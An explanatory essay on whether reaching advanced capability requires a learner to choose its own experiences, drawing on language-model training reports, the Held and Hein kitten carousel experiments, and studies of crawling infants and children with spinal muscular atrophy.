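# Does reaching advanced capability require a learner to choose its own experiences?

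## What choosing one's experiences means, and the argument at issue

Researchers in psychology and machine learning distinguish learners that influence what they experience from learners that only receive it. A toddler with a new toy has a lot of influence. She may bang it at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or imagine what else the toy could do, and she switches between these ways of learning by herself, as Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*.

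A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has almost no influence over its experiences at first. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in text that other people have selected. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six models, four of which trained on the same 22 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and other text. The data for the family included roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which software pipelines had generated. Engineers set the proportions in advance, using small experiments to predict how each mix would affect test scores at full size. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a separate firm, DatologyAI, curated all the pretraining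 data for Arcee's models and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of it. Dupoux and his co-authors describe learning in such systems as "outsourced" to human experts.

Whether a learner can become highly capable without ever choosing its own experiences matters beyond the design of training methods. If it must choose, and if a system that chooses is an agent, then pursuing advanced capability leads to agents even if nobody intends to build them. The answer depends heavily on what "choosing" and "require" mean.

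### Four senses of choosing

**Self-produced input** is sensory input that changes because of the learner's own actions. A person who turns a cup in her hand sees its far side because she turned it, whether or not she wanted to see it. For *Infant exuberant object play at home* (2022), Orit Herzberg and colleagues filmed 40 infants aged 13 to 23 months and counted 10,015 bouts of handling objects, with a median length of 9.8 seconds. According to *Let Babies Play!* (2021), a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development, the infants spent 60% of their time this way and gave boxes, pillows and remote controls as much time as toys. Much of infants' everyday practice has no goal, according to *Learning while developing*, the abstract of an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Another abstract, *Embodied and Embedded Learning*, describes the infant as creating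 an ideal curriculum "serendipitously". Infants can evidently produce rich experience without selecting it for what it will teach.

**Query selection**, which machine-learning researchers call active learning, means choosing the next example, question or experiment based on what one has learned so far. Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-Directed Learning*, give the example of a child who leafs through a storybook, stops at a picture that interests her and asks an adult what the thing is called. The child chooses which thing she learns the name of, even though the adult supplies the name.

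**Own-policy data**, or on-policy data, is data that the learner's current behaviour generates, including its mistakes. Someone learning to ride a bicycle finds out what happens when she wobbles. Hours of film of expert cyclists would show few wobbles like hers, and the situations she gets into change as she improves.

**Self-set problems** are tasks or goals that the learner, rather than a teacher or designer, chooses to work on. For example, a child who decides to put every block in the bucket, without being asked, has chosen what counts as success.

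A learner can have some of these without the others. A piano pupil practising a piece her teacher assigned hears her own wrong notes, so she has self-produced input and own-policy data. If she goes back to the bar she keeps missing, she is also selecting queries, but her teacher still set the problem. The later training of the largest *K2-Horizon* model is similar. The model acts in a software sandbox, uses a search engine or talks to a simulated user. A checking program scores the result, and the engineers' training procedure makes successful behaviour more likely. The model's searches affect what text it receives next, and its failed attempts become training data, but the engineers supply the tasks and the standard of success.

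Some cases are hard to classify. Training for *Motif 3* (2026), another language model, began with a mixture of 19 datasets, and its developers adjusted the proportions continuously over 12.5 trillion tokens. Adjustment on a timetable is a teacher's lesson plan, while adjustment in response to the model's progress comes closer to query selection, although the designers still wrote the rule for choosing the data.

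Two people can also share the choice of what one of them experiences. Karmazyn-Raz and Smith (2023), in *Sampling statistics are like story creation*, watched 32 toddlers, each with a parent, for ten minutes in a room with 32 toys. The toddlers handled about 15 different toys on average and the parents about 17, and the toys a toddler handled most tended to be the ones the parent handled most (average rank correlation 0.64). *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020), a review of research on movement and perception, treats activity as a matter of degree along at least three dimensions: who initiates an action, who controls it while it is under way, and how closely the learner monitors it.

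### Terms from machine learning, and the yoked design

A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation. Researchers write it π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. In reinforcement learning the system acts, receives a score, called a reward, and becomes likelier to repeat what scored well. The aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

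where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The average E runs over the situations that the policy itself leads to. Change the policy, and the data change with it. Pretraining also optimises an average, namely the model's prediction error, but it takes that average over a collection of text that does not depend on the model. A better prediction of one page has no effect on what the next page contains.

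Offline learning falls between these two. The system learns how to act from a fixed record of behaviour, with no new interaction, like someone learning to drive only from dashboard recordings. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs, which lets a later learner benefit from experiences that an earlier one gathered for itself. These methods can be combined. *K2-Horizon* finishes its smallest model with on-policy distillation, in which the student model learns from text it has produced itself, mistakes included, and teacher models provide the standard for correcting it.

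To test whether choice itself helps learning, psychologists often use a yoked design, in which one participant controls the input and a partner receives the same input in the same order without control. Gureckis and Markant distinguish two benefits of choosing. A learner who chooses may get more informative data, which they call a data-driven benefit. She may also learn more from the same data because deciding what to look at made her think harder about the problem, which they call a decision-driven benefit. Since both partners receive identical data, better learning by the one in control appears to be a decision-driven benefit.

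The inference is less secure than it looks, because the passive partner may be bored, distracted by the lack of control, or a moment late in attending to each new item. The active partner also picks examples that test her own guesses, so a partner with different guesses learns less from the same data. Experimenters also cannot easily see how passive the passive partner is. Bermejo and colleagues describe an experiment in which blindfolded participants had an arm moved for them towards a source of sound. One said afterwards that she had been practically asleep, another that he had followed every movement with great attention, and the experimenters generally could not tell such differences by watching. A yoked design can therefore exaggerate the value of control if the passive partner stops paying attention, or hide it if that partner is mentally active in ways nobody measured.

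### What "require" can mean

The dispute over whether learning to perceive requires self-generated movement goes back in part to a 1963 experiment with kittens. Bermejo and colleagues sort the views in this dispute by the causal role that movement has in each. The same division works for views on choosing experiences in general.

A *contextual* factor changes how something happens but not whether it happens. If choice is contextual, learners do better or faster with it but can manage without it. The psychologist James Gibson took roughly this view of movement, holding that being moved passively should be enough to pick up the relevant information. An *enabling* factor is causally necessary, so the learning does not occur without it. Eleanor Gibson, who was married to James and studied how infants learn to perceive, was closer to this position. A *constitutive* factor is part of what the thing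 is. If choice is constitutive, taking in data without acting would not be learning at all.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, comes close to the constitutive view in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with him and his former student Khurram Javed. "We always act and we learn," Sutton says, and he finds it odd that anyone needs a special term for learning that continues. But he grants that prior knowledge is useful, and Javed doesn't object to pretraining itself. They object that the model stops learning when people start using it.

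A fourth reading is that learning without choice may be possible but too expensive. A long enough record of random legal chess moves would contain every brilliant game ever played, but almost all of it would be useless, and nobody could afford to store it or train on it. For a developer with a limited budget, that is much the same as impossible. However, cheaper computation or a better algorithm could remove a requirement that rests on cost.

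These readings have to be tested differently. A single passive learner that acquires an ability refutes the claim that choice is causally necessary for that ability, but not the claim that choice helps. Testing the claim that passive learning would take too many resources requires knowing how much the passive learner used. The constitutive claim is the hardest to test, because its defenders can count activity that observers cannot see. Bermejo and colleagues include shifts of attention, and even the mental effort of almost completely paralysed patients who learn to operate a computer through a brain implant or similar interface. This is a reasonable view of minds, but it is too broad to imply that a learner must choose what it is shown.

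### The argument in four premises

The argument that capability leads to agents runs as follows.

1. Advanced capability needs experiences that existing or random data will not supply at an affordable cost.
2. The learner itself must choose those experiences. A teacher, a designer or an earlier learner cannot choose them on its behalf.
3. A system that chooses its experiences well is an agent.
4. Developers compete on capability, so they will build such systems whatever they intend.

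Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue for the first premise. They say that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up or soon will use up most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, and that human data by definition lacks new theorems and discoveries. They also argue that a fixed method of making synthetic data will not be enough, because a system that keeps improving will outgrow it. Their main example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system.

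Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, go further and say that increasingly general intelligence arises "if and only if" open-ended exploration supports it. They call one model more general than another, relative to a set of tasks, if it performs acceptably on more of them and at least matches the other wherever the other performs acceptably. They equate general intelligence with continual improvement by this measure. A finite dataset would not sustain endless improvement, because it is incomplete and goes out of date, but it could be enough to reach a fixed and very high level, such as that of a good research physicist. The first premise is false for a given level of capability if some system reaches that level from existing or undirected data at a price developers can pay.

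Even if new experiences are necessary, the learner may not have to choose them. Jiang and colleagues ask what data "the system designer (or the system itself)" should collect next, which allows for either to choose. In the Sequoia interview, Javed gives a reason to prefer the system. People decide which synthetic data are good, he says, so human expertise becomes the bottleneck. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, like a bat, experts would first have to work out what the right data were. His interviewer objected that measured improvement could settle which data are good, and that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulations and fix them whenever they departed from reality.

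He argues in his reply that human choosing is slow and expensive, but he does not show that it cannot work. The second premise needs one of those two claims to be established for the capability in question. A passive learner trained on data picked by a teacher or an earlier learner would count against the premise if it did as well as a learner that chose its own. Successful distillation would also count against it, even if the first model had to explore for itself, because the premise is about every learner that reaches that level, not only the first.

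The third premise depends on what "agent" means. Agency here means choosing actions for their expected effects, in pursuit of a goal, and it comes in degrees of breadth, duration and independence. A program that sorts photographs and has a person label whichever one it classifies with the least confidence is choosing its data. If that makes it an agent, the premise is true almost by definition and nothing alarming follows. The more important version of the premise, which also underlies the claim that software tools tend to become agents, is that choosing experiences *well* requires broad and lasting goals that the system pursues with some independence. A system that was excellent at choosing what to learn from, but showed no sign of such goals in anything else it did, would refute this version.

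The fourth premise relies on capability pressure, the incentive for developers to adopt whatever makes their systems more capable or more useful. There are signs of this incentive. *K2-Horizon* describes models designed for agentic tasks, which are long jobs that involve searching, writing code and using software. Their training included records of agents at work well before the final stage, and the largest model reportedly beats four rivals on a test of tool use. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. But these developers want to build agents, so their conduct is weak evidence about what happens to developers who do not. Evidence against the premise would be a developer that declined to build agents and stayed competitive, or a law or agreement that held even though developers could have gained by breaking it. The pressure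 could also produce agents for reasons unrelated to learning, since customers may pay for systems that act on their behalf even if passive training would have made those systems just as capable.

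## Moving and being moved: the kitten experiments

The best-known evidence that a learner must produce its own experiences comes from an experiment on twenty kittens, which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963 as *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*. Writers on perception still cite it for the claim that an animal cannot learn to use its eyes while something else carries it around. The yoked experiment studied a very basic kind of input, the way a scene shifts when an animal walks.

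### The carousel

Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens, each pair from a different litter. Eight pairs lived in darkness from birth until the active kitten was strong enough to pull its partner, at 8 to 12 weeks. The other two pairs spent three hours a day in the lit apparatus from the age of two weeks, in holders that stopped them from walking, and began the experiment proper at ten weeks.

The apparatus was a small carousel inside a drum with vertical stripes on its wall. The active kitten walked in a harness at one end of a bar that turned on a central post. The passive kitten sat in a gondola at the other end, and a mechanical linkage moved the gondola to match the active kitten's turns and circuits. The passive kitten could move its legs, but this did not move the gondola. Both kittens saw much the same stripes for three hours a day, then went back to the dark.

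The kittens took three main tests. In the paw-placement test, an experimenter lowered the kitten towards the edge of a table. A kitten with normal visual control stretches out its paws before it touches the table. The visual cliff is a platform with a surface just below it on one side and, under glass, a surface far below it on the other. A kitten that perceives depth steps down on the shallow side. The blink test checked whether the kitten blinked when an object came quickly towards its face.

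In the eight dark-reared pairs, the active kittens began to place their paws after 9 to 63 hours in the carousel, about 30 on average. Each of the ten active kittens stepped down on the shallow side of the cliff in all 12 of its trials. Their partners, after the same number of hours, did not place their paws or blink, and chose the shallow side in 4 to 8 of 12 trials, about as often as expected by chance. The two pairs with earlier experience of light showed the same difference after more than 120 hours. The passive kittens' pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects, so blindness does not explain the difference.

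Secondary accounts differ on the amount of exposure. Bermejo and colleagues report three hours a day for eight weeks, or 168 hours, which is more than any pair received. Eight weeks was the age at which the youngest pairs started.

After 48 hours of freedom in a lit room, the passive kittens passed the tests they had failed. That gave them about as much waking time in the light as the quicker active kittens had needed, so their recovery isn't evidence that they had learned anything on the carousel. But it does show that they could still acquire whatever they lacked at a later age.

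All three tests also require movement, so a kitten that saw the drop but had not learned how to move in response would fail too. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, mention the possibility that both kittens had the same visual experience and only one had learned to connect it with motor commands. The experiment cannot rule this out, so it is safer to conclude that the passive kittens had not learned to guide their movements by sight than that they could not see depth.

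### Held's theory of correlated movement

Held had reached the idea behind the carousel through experiments on adults. When a person turns her head to the left, the scene slides to the right across her eyes. Physiologists use "reafference" for sensory change caused by the perceiver's own movement and "exafference" for change with an outside cause, such as a passing car. The two can look the same, so the brain needs a way to tell them apart.

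In Held's version, the brain stores each motor command together with the sensory change that came with it. When it issues the command again, it retrieves that change and compares it with the actual one. If the two match, the world has stayed still, and if they differ, an object has moved. In a stable environment each movement has regular consequences, so commands and sensory changes become highly correlated, and the animal can use this correlation to steer. A kitten in a gondola issues no commands that predict what it will see next, so on this theory it has nothing to learn from.

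Held used prisms to change the correlation in people who had already learned it. In one study, he and Hein asked participants to mark where the corners of a square appeared to be, before and after practice. During practice, they looked towards their own hand through a prism, which shifted everything sideways. Some moved the hand themselves, some had an experimenter move it, and some kept it still. Only those who moved it themselves learned to correct for the shift. In another study, people wore prisms while they walked or rode in a wheelchair pushed by an experimenter, and again only the walkers adapted. According to Bermejo and colleagues, though, a few passive participants across these studies adapted partly or fully.

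Held then let the people in wheelchairs drive themselves. They now chose when and where to move, but they still did not adapt. Held and his co-author concluded that the feedback has to come from the particular behaviour that needs correcting, which here was walking. This is awkward for anyone who takes the carousel to show the value of choice, since choosing did not help these participants. Bermejo and colleagues suggest that steering a wheelchair was too unfamiliar, and predict that people would adapt given more time, and that experienced wheelchair users would adapt sooner.

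Held did not think his learner looked for useful experiences, either. The system he proposed in 1961 "neither selects nor filters the incoming signals", and he warned against explaining adaptation by assuming an inner intelligence that already knows which information is worth having.

### One eye at a time

Hein, Held and Gower (1970) gave a single kitten both kinds of experience, to address the worry that three hours a day in the carousel's gondola might make a kitten timid or listless in general. One eye was open while the kitten walked, and the other was open while the apparatus carried it. The kitten stretched out its paws and avoided the deep side of the cliff when it used the "active" eye, but failed both tests when it used the "passive" one.

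A kitten that was too frightened or too inactive to respond would have failed with both eyes. However, the result does not rule out inattention, because the kitten may have lost interest whenever it was carried and paid no attention to what the passive eye saw.

The same researchers took kittens that had already ridden passively and gave them the active role for a few hours a day. These kittens needed significantly more hours to acquire paw extension than kittens that had always walked, so being carried had apparently interfered with their later learning. Held's theory can explain this. When a kitten in the gondola moves its legs, the stripes go by independently of those movements, so the kitten has some evidence that the two are unrelated.

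A further experiment showed that this learning can be limited to one eye. Kittens that had never seen their own paws put out their forelegs as a surface approached, but could not aim them. When Hein, Held and Gower let a kitten see its limbs with only one eye, it could aim them using that eye but not the other.

Hein then asked whether walking was the right movement to study. He proposed that visual skills build on one another in a fixed order. Eye movements first give the animal a map that relates the position of the eye to places in the scene. With that map it learns to turn its head towards what it sees, then to walk by sight, and finally to reach. If so, a kitten whose eye cannot move should never learn to walk by sight, however freely it walks.

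*Animal Preparations to Assess Neurophysiological Effects of Bio-Dynamic Environments* (Hein, 1980), a progress report to the US Office of Naval Research, describes the tests. Hein cut the nerves to the muscles of one eye in five dark-reared kittens and sewed the other eye shut. The kittens then lived in a normal, lit laboratory. For 12 weeks they kept bumping into things and misjudged a gap whenever the far side was not straight ahead. In the 13th week the nerves began to grow back and the eye began to move. A week later the kittens ran through an obstacle course without a collision. Hein cut the nerves of four other kittens where they could not regrow, and those animals still had no visually guided behaviour after a year.

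Surgery like this affects more than eye movement, so Hein tested several other explanations. The operation blurs near objects, so he blurred the vision of four other kittens with eye drops that left the eye free to move; they learned within a week. The operation also disturbs the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns, but four kittens without working balance organs, which that reflex depends on, eventually learned as well. Kittens that had grown up in the light and could already steer by sight before the operation kept the skill afterwards, which showed that eye movements were needed only for learning it.

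Hein reported a preliminary result from two kittens, each with one remaining eye. The eye moved normally, but he had cut the nerve branch that reports the state of its muscles to the brain. The kittens walked where they liked but lacked a sense of where the eye was pointing, and after two weeks in the light neither could guide its movements by sight. Two animals is a small sample, but the result suggests that movement matters for the information it brings and is not enough without it.

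Kittens could also get round the requirement. If a kitten with one paralysed eye walked about with both eyes open, it could later guide itself with the paralysed eye alone, apparently because that eye had benefited from the other's movement.

### Kittens that learned without walking

Other studies did not always reproduce Held's results. Bermejo and colleagues list seven that found no significant difference between active and passive movement in adaptation to prisms and similar devices, and two more in which people adapted without moving at all. In one of Held's experiments, people looked through prisms at scattered spots. Because they saw no lines, they could learn that straight lines now looked curved only from the link between their movements and what they saw. Gyr, Willey and Henry (1979), in *Motor-sensory feedback and geometry of visual space*, repeated part of this experiment with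 the prism in two orientations and found no effect in either. They judged that the original study had turned the prism in a direction that produces little effect and had placed demands on attention, and they called for more experiments on both factors. They also suggested that the whole case for motor processes in perception might need to be re-examined.

Other critics explained the prism studies differently. Someone who looks at her hand through a prism sees it in one place and feels it in another. They thought noticing this discrepancy would be enough to correct the error, and the discrepancy is the same whoever moves the hand. Irving Rock, a psychologist who worked on perceptual adaptation, held that movement matters only because it lets the perceiver register certain information. By the 1970s most researchers in the field agreed that self-produced movement helps people adapt to prisms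 but is not essential.

The kitten result was harder to settle. Richard Walk, who had developed the visual cliff with Eleanor Gibson, had also found that active kittens did better. His papers include a file of kitten data from the 1960s headed *At 27 days the active animals were significantly better* than the passive ones on the initial test. In a later study, he and his colleagues asked whether passive kittens fail because riding past blank stripes is boring. Some kittens sat in stationary carts facing a track with toy cars racing round it. Others rode in a go-cart that moved when the kitten lifted its head and closed a small switch. Neither group could walk during its time in the light, yet both learned to tell the shallow side of the cliff from the deep one. Kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not.

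Like Held and Hein, Walk found that a dull passive ride teaches a kitten little about depth, but he gave a different reason. His study is strong evidence against the claim that kittens have to walk to learn about depth. It is weaker evidence for his view that attention is sufficient, because the kittens that watched the cars kept moving their heads and eyes. Bermejo and colleagues point out that these movements were frequent and could themselves have taught the kittens about depth, and that the kittens might have stopped paying attention if they had been unable to look around.

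### Attention, control and mismatch

A passive kitten in the carousel differs from its partner in at least three ways: it may pay less attention, it has no control over when the scene moves, and its leg movements do not match what it sees. Held and Hein's design changes all three together. The later studies separate them to some extent.

| Learner | Walked by itself | Controlled when it moved through the scene | Eyes free to move | Learned to use sight on the test |
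|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active carousel kitten | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Passive carousel kitten | no | no | yes | no |
| Kitten watching toy cars | no | no (it stayed still) | yes | yes |
| Kitten in the head-operated go-cart | no | partly | yes | yes |
| Kitten whose only open eye was paralysed | yes | yes | no | no |

Control over timing cannot be essential, since the kittens that watched toy cars learned without it. It also did not guarantee learning for the kittens with a paralysed eye, which controlled all their own walking, or for the people who drove their own wheelchairs and decided when to set off. The go-cart kittens may have benefited from control because it kept them interested.

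Attention explains the results with the toy cars and the go-cart well, but it explains the results with paralysed eyes much less well. In one of Hein's experiments, six kittens had one normal and one paralysed eye and used them on alternate days, walking freely on both. Within a week, all six could steer with the normal eye, but none could with the paralysed one. The kittens were presumably paying attention whichever eye they used.

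Mismatch between body and vision is the hardest of the three to remove. Alexander Attinger and his colleagues built a modern carousel for mice, described in *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex* (2018). The mice grew up in the dark except for six two-hour sessions of virtual reality, which they had in pairs. Both mice in a pair ran on balls, each in front of a screen that showed a corridor, but one mouse's running moved the corridor on both screens, and the other's had no effect. Afterwards every mouse controlled its own screen, and the researchers recorded from the visual part of the brain, sometimes freezing the picture for a second.

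When the picture froze, an average of 40% of the recorded excitatory cells responded in mice that had controlled the corridor, compared with 26% in their yoked partners. The partners' cells responded about as strongly when the same freeze was replayed while the mouse stood still, so they were reacting simply to the picture stopping. In the mice with normal experience, the cells reacted mainly when the picture stopped while running should have kept it moving, which is the comparison between expected and actual input that Held's theory requires. Attinger's explanation is that running excites these cells and the moving scene inhibits them. The two signals normally cancel, so a cell fires when the scene stops but the mouse keeps running. Both groups responded normally to running and to visual motion taken separately. Widmer et al. (2022) describe these mismatch responses as absent in mice without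 this experience until they first encounter normal coupling, but Attinger's figures suggest that the responses are weak and unselective rather than absent.

But the yoked mouse was still running, and its movements were unrelated to the corridor's. Froese and Ortiz-Garin object that disconnecting an animal from its input in this way removes its influence and also destroys the regular relation between its movements and its sensations. A mouse that learns to ignore its running when it predicts the corridor has learned correctly from the only lit environment it has known. Its brain may have developed differently because of what the data contained, rather than because the mouse lacked control.

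A fairer comparison would give the passive partner the same body movements as well as the same input. Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried this with 35 pairs of blindfolded people. Both members of a pair held devices that were fixed to one sliding bar and vibrated according to the distance of an object. They had to judge which of two objects was wider, one 5 cm across and the other 8 cm. One person slid the bar while the other rested a hand on it and let it move with the bar. The researchers found no evidence that controlling the bar made the kind of difference the stronger theories predict. Some participants said afterwards that they had used tricks that did not involve perceiving space, which weakens the result. The participants were also adults whose senses had developed long before, so the study provides little evidence about how a kitten first learns to see. Nobody appears to have run the matched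 version with young animals. It would be difficult, because an animal whose legs somebody else moves still doesn't feel the effort of moving or send commands to its muscles.

### The sense of choosing at stake

The carousel tested the effect of input produced by a kitten's own movement. The active kitten could decide when to walk, how fast and in which direction, but the drum had the same stripes all the way round, so no decision could lead to a more useful lesson than any other. It would probably have learned just as well by wandering at random. The passive kitten received data from another animal's behaviour, and machine-learning researchers have since copied that feature in experiments with pairs of reinforcement-learning systems, where mistakes matter more than movement.

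Walking best fits the contextual meaning of "require" set out earlier, because kittens learn about depth more readily if they walk but can learn without it. Eye movement, with some sense of where the eyes point, comes closer to being an enabling condition, at least for steering by sight. Steering by sight involves relating what one sees to one's own body, so it is unsurprising that another animal's movements could not supply the necessary data about that body. It does not follow that learning about the rest of the world has the same requirement. Children who cannot walk provide one test of how far it extends.

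Hein's kittens with a permanently paralysed eye had more choice than any kitten in the carousel, since they lived in the light for a year and could walk up to whatever interested them. They still bumped into things, because choosing where to go did not give them the one kind of feedback they needed.

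## Children who explore, children who cannot, and learners given a choice

Infants usually start to crawl in the second half of their first year. Soon afterwards, they become wary of drops and get better at finding hidden toys. Nine-month-olds who crawl are also more likely than those who don't to copy an action they saw a day earlier, using a different toy in a new place. Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013) argue in *The role of locomotion in psychological development* that moving around causes some of these changes. Researchers cannot restrict children's movement as Held and Hein's carousel did, so most of the evidence comes from infants who happen to differ in how much they have moved.

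### Crawling and the search for hidden toys

Many of these studies use the A-not-B task, which the psychologist Jean Piaget introduced. An experimenter hides a toy in one place, A, and lets the infant find it, usually several times. Then she hides it in a second place, B, while the infant watches. Infants of eight or nine months often search at A again, and they do worse the longer they have to wait before reaching. They usually stop making this mistake around 12 months.

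By then most infants can also crawl, so the two abilities would improve together even if neither affected the other. A 12-month-old has a more mature brain than an eight-month-old and more practice at reaching. Some psychologists have attributed the improvement entirely to the maturation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps people hold things in mind and resist habits.

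To hold age constant, Rosanne Kermoian and Joseph Campos tested infants who were all eight and a half months old. Among those with at least nine weeks' experience of moving on hands and knees or in a baby-walker (a wheeled frame with a seat), 76% searched correctly at B after a three-second delay, compared with 13% of those who could not yet move about. But an infant who crawls early may be ahead in other ways too. Baby-walkers help with this problem because parents decide when to provide one, so an infant can have weeks of experience moving about before she can crawl. Parents may still provide one sooner for a lively infant.

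Infants who crawled on their bellies did no better than infants who did not crawl at all, even after as many as nine weeks of practice. Kermoian and Campos suggested that belly crawling takes so much effort that infants have little attention left for their surroundings. If so, an infant has to notice the changes in her view as well as cause them by moving.

Bai and Bertenthal found the same pattern in 33-week-old infants. They hid an object under one of two cups and then moved the infant round to the other side of the table. On the first trial, hands-and-knees crawlers found the object 72% of the time, belly crawlers 30% and infants who did not crawl 25%. When the researchers instead turned the table and left the infant in place, the groups did not differ.

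Infants in Beijing who began to crawl two to four months later than is usual in North America did poorly on the A-not-B task until they had some crawling experience, regardless of the age they started. Seven infants with spina bifida, a spinal condition that delays crawling, found a hidden toy on 14% of trials before they could crawl and 64% afterwards. But they took the test every month, so by then they were also older and had more practice at it.

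Crawling and walking may also help indirectly, by changing what adults do. According to *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a 2026 review, infants who walk are more likely than crawlers to fetch distant objects and take them to their mothers. The review also reports that caregivers treat infants differently as their motor skills improve. Some of the infants' useful new experience may therefore come from other people's choices.

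In 2013 Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that locomotion causes better search. They had stronger evidence about wariness of heights. Researchers randomly chose some infants who could not crawl to practise in a motorised cart that moved when they pulled a joystick. These infants later swayed more than the comparison infants when walls moved at the edge of their vision, and their heart rates differed more between the deep and shallow sides of a visual cliff. But the comparison infants had no rides, so the experiment cannot show whether steering mattered. Testing that would require a group that took the same rides while somebody else steered, like the passive kittens. Some of the comparison infants also showed signs of wariness, so there appears to be more than one way to acquire it.

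### Children who had never crawled or walked

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Children with type 2 can sit but cannot crawl or walk. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) describes three studies of such children in France. None of the children had ever crawled, walked or driven a motorised wheelchair.

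In the first study, an experimenter hid a small object under one of several cups on a tray, then turned the tray halfway round before the child could search. Twelve children with the disease, aged 21 to 36 months, did as well as healthy children of the same age. But a child who had missed something by never crawling might still pass this test, because Bai and Bertenthal's crawlers had an advantage only when they themselves changed position, not when the table turned.

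The second study, Rivière and Lécuyer's *The C-not-B error* (2003), compared 14 children with the disease and 14 healthy children, with an average age of 29 months. The experimenter moved a toy, out of sight, between three hiding places. The children with the disease searched correctly, while the healthy children tended to go to the last hiding place. The researchers suspected that the healthy children were answering on impulse, so in a further experiment they changed the time between the hiding and the child's response. The healthy children then did much better, so the original difference probably had more to do with self-restraint than with understanding space. Muscle weakness may have contributed by slowing the reach, but weakness alone would not explain why the children with the disease were slower to start reaching only on the first trial.

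The third study tested 12 children with the disease, aged 24 to 37 months, and 12 healthy children on words such as "in", "under" and "behind". The two groups understood the words equally well. The children with the disease were better at producing them, especially the French for "in front of" and "behind", which are among the hardest for children to learn.

The samples are small, and a moderate disadvantage could easily go undetected in a group of 12. The children were also about two and a half years old, while the crawling studies mostly tested infants under one. They might have been behind at nine months and caught up in some other way. Even so, children who had never moved themselves from place to place could search for objects and talk about space at least as well as their peers. Locomotion is not necessary for those abilities, though it may help them develop sooner.

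### More severe disease, and children on the new drugs

Type 1 of the disease is more severe. Symptoms begin before six months, and without treatment children never sit unsupported. In *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021) studied 22 such children aged 3 to 11, all of whom needed machines to help them breathe. The children took Raven's matrices, a test of picking the piece that completes a pattern. An examiner pointed to each possible answer in turn, and the child signalled yes or no, in some cases with an eye movement. Their median IQ was 120, and the most disabled children did as well as the others.

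This is remarkable for children who could barely handle an object, but it probably overstates how well children with type 1 do in general. The study included only those who had a reliable signal for yes and no, and it compared them with published norms for children who took the test in the ordinary way. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) reviewed nine earlier studies across the types of the disease. Three found normal performance, three above average in some respects, and three below average. Poor results were more common in studies that included type 1. In one of them, 12 children with type 1 matched pictures and symbols using an eye-tracking screen. They did as well as healthy children on the easiest task but worse on three harder ones, possibly because some were new to the equipment.

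Drugs introduced since 2016 have allowed children with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy to live longer and move more. Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, assessed 32 treated children aged 18 to 30 months. The children's median cognitive score was 85, compared with an average of 100 for all children, and their median language score was 80. Cognitive scores rose with fine motor skill, such as the ability to grasp small things (rank correlation 0.65), but were not significantly related to a measure of overall movement. *Neurodevelopmental screening in children with early-onset spinal muscular atrophy* reports similarly mixed results from questionnaires for the parents of 37 children who had type 1 or were likely to develop it. It classes 43% of the children as at little or no developmental risk and 27% as delayed in two or more areas.

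The treated children in Biagi's study moved far better than the untreated ones in Zappa's. Their median score on the same 64-point movement scale was 51.5, compared with 32 for the milder untreated group and 13 for the more severe one. Yet the treated children had lower cognitive scores. The two studies used different tests on children of different ages, so the lower scores don't show that movement did the treated children no good. Some of their cognitive tasks also required them to reach for or handle objects, which may also account for part of the link between cognitive scores and fine motor skill.

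That link could mean that children learn by handling things, or that more severe disease affects both the hands and the brain. The protein these children lack is present throughout the body, and *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy*, another 2026 review, cites animal experiments in which a shortage of it impaired the growth of new cells in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. A low score in a child with type 1 is therefore weak evidence that lack of exploration holds children back, while a high score is more informative because it shows what a child can achieve with very little movement.

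### What these children could still choose

A child who cannot crawl can still decide what to look at. Children with type 2 can also turn their heads, reach for nearby things and ask questions, and clinicians have noted that they observe their surroundings keenly. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière add that the children are skilled at getting adults to act for them. A girl who tells her father to put the doll behind the chair has chosen an experiment, even though he carries it out. She has more reason than most children to learn the word "behind", which might explain the results of the third French study.

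Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière offer this as a hypothesis, and nobody seems to have counted how often these children direct adults or measured what they learn from it. They also discuss an alternative explanation, that the children simply pay closer attention. On either account, the children are selecting their experience. They have lost a great deal of self-produced input but kept query selection and self-set problems. Even the most disabled children in Zappa's study could control something well enough to say yes and no. To show that a child can learn without any choice, researchers would need one who could neither direct her gaze nor get anyone to respond to her, and no ethical experiment could create such a child.

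### Giving and withholding choice

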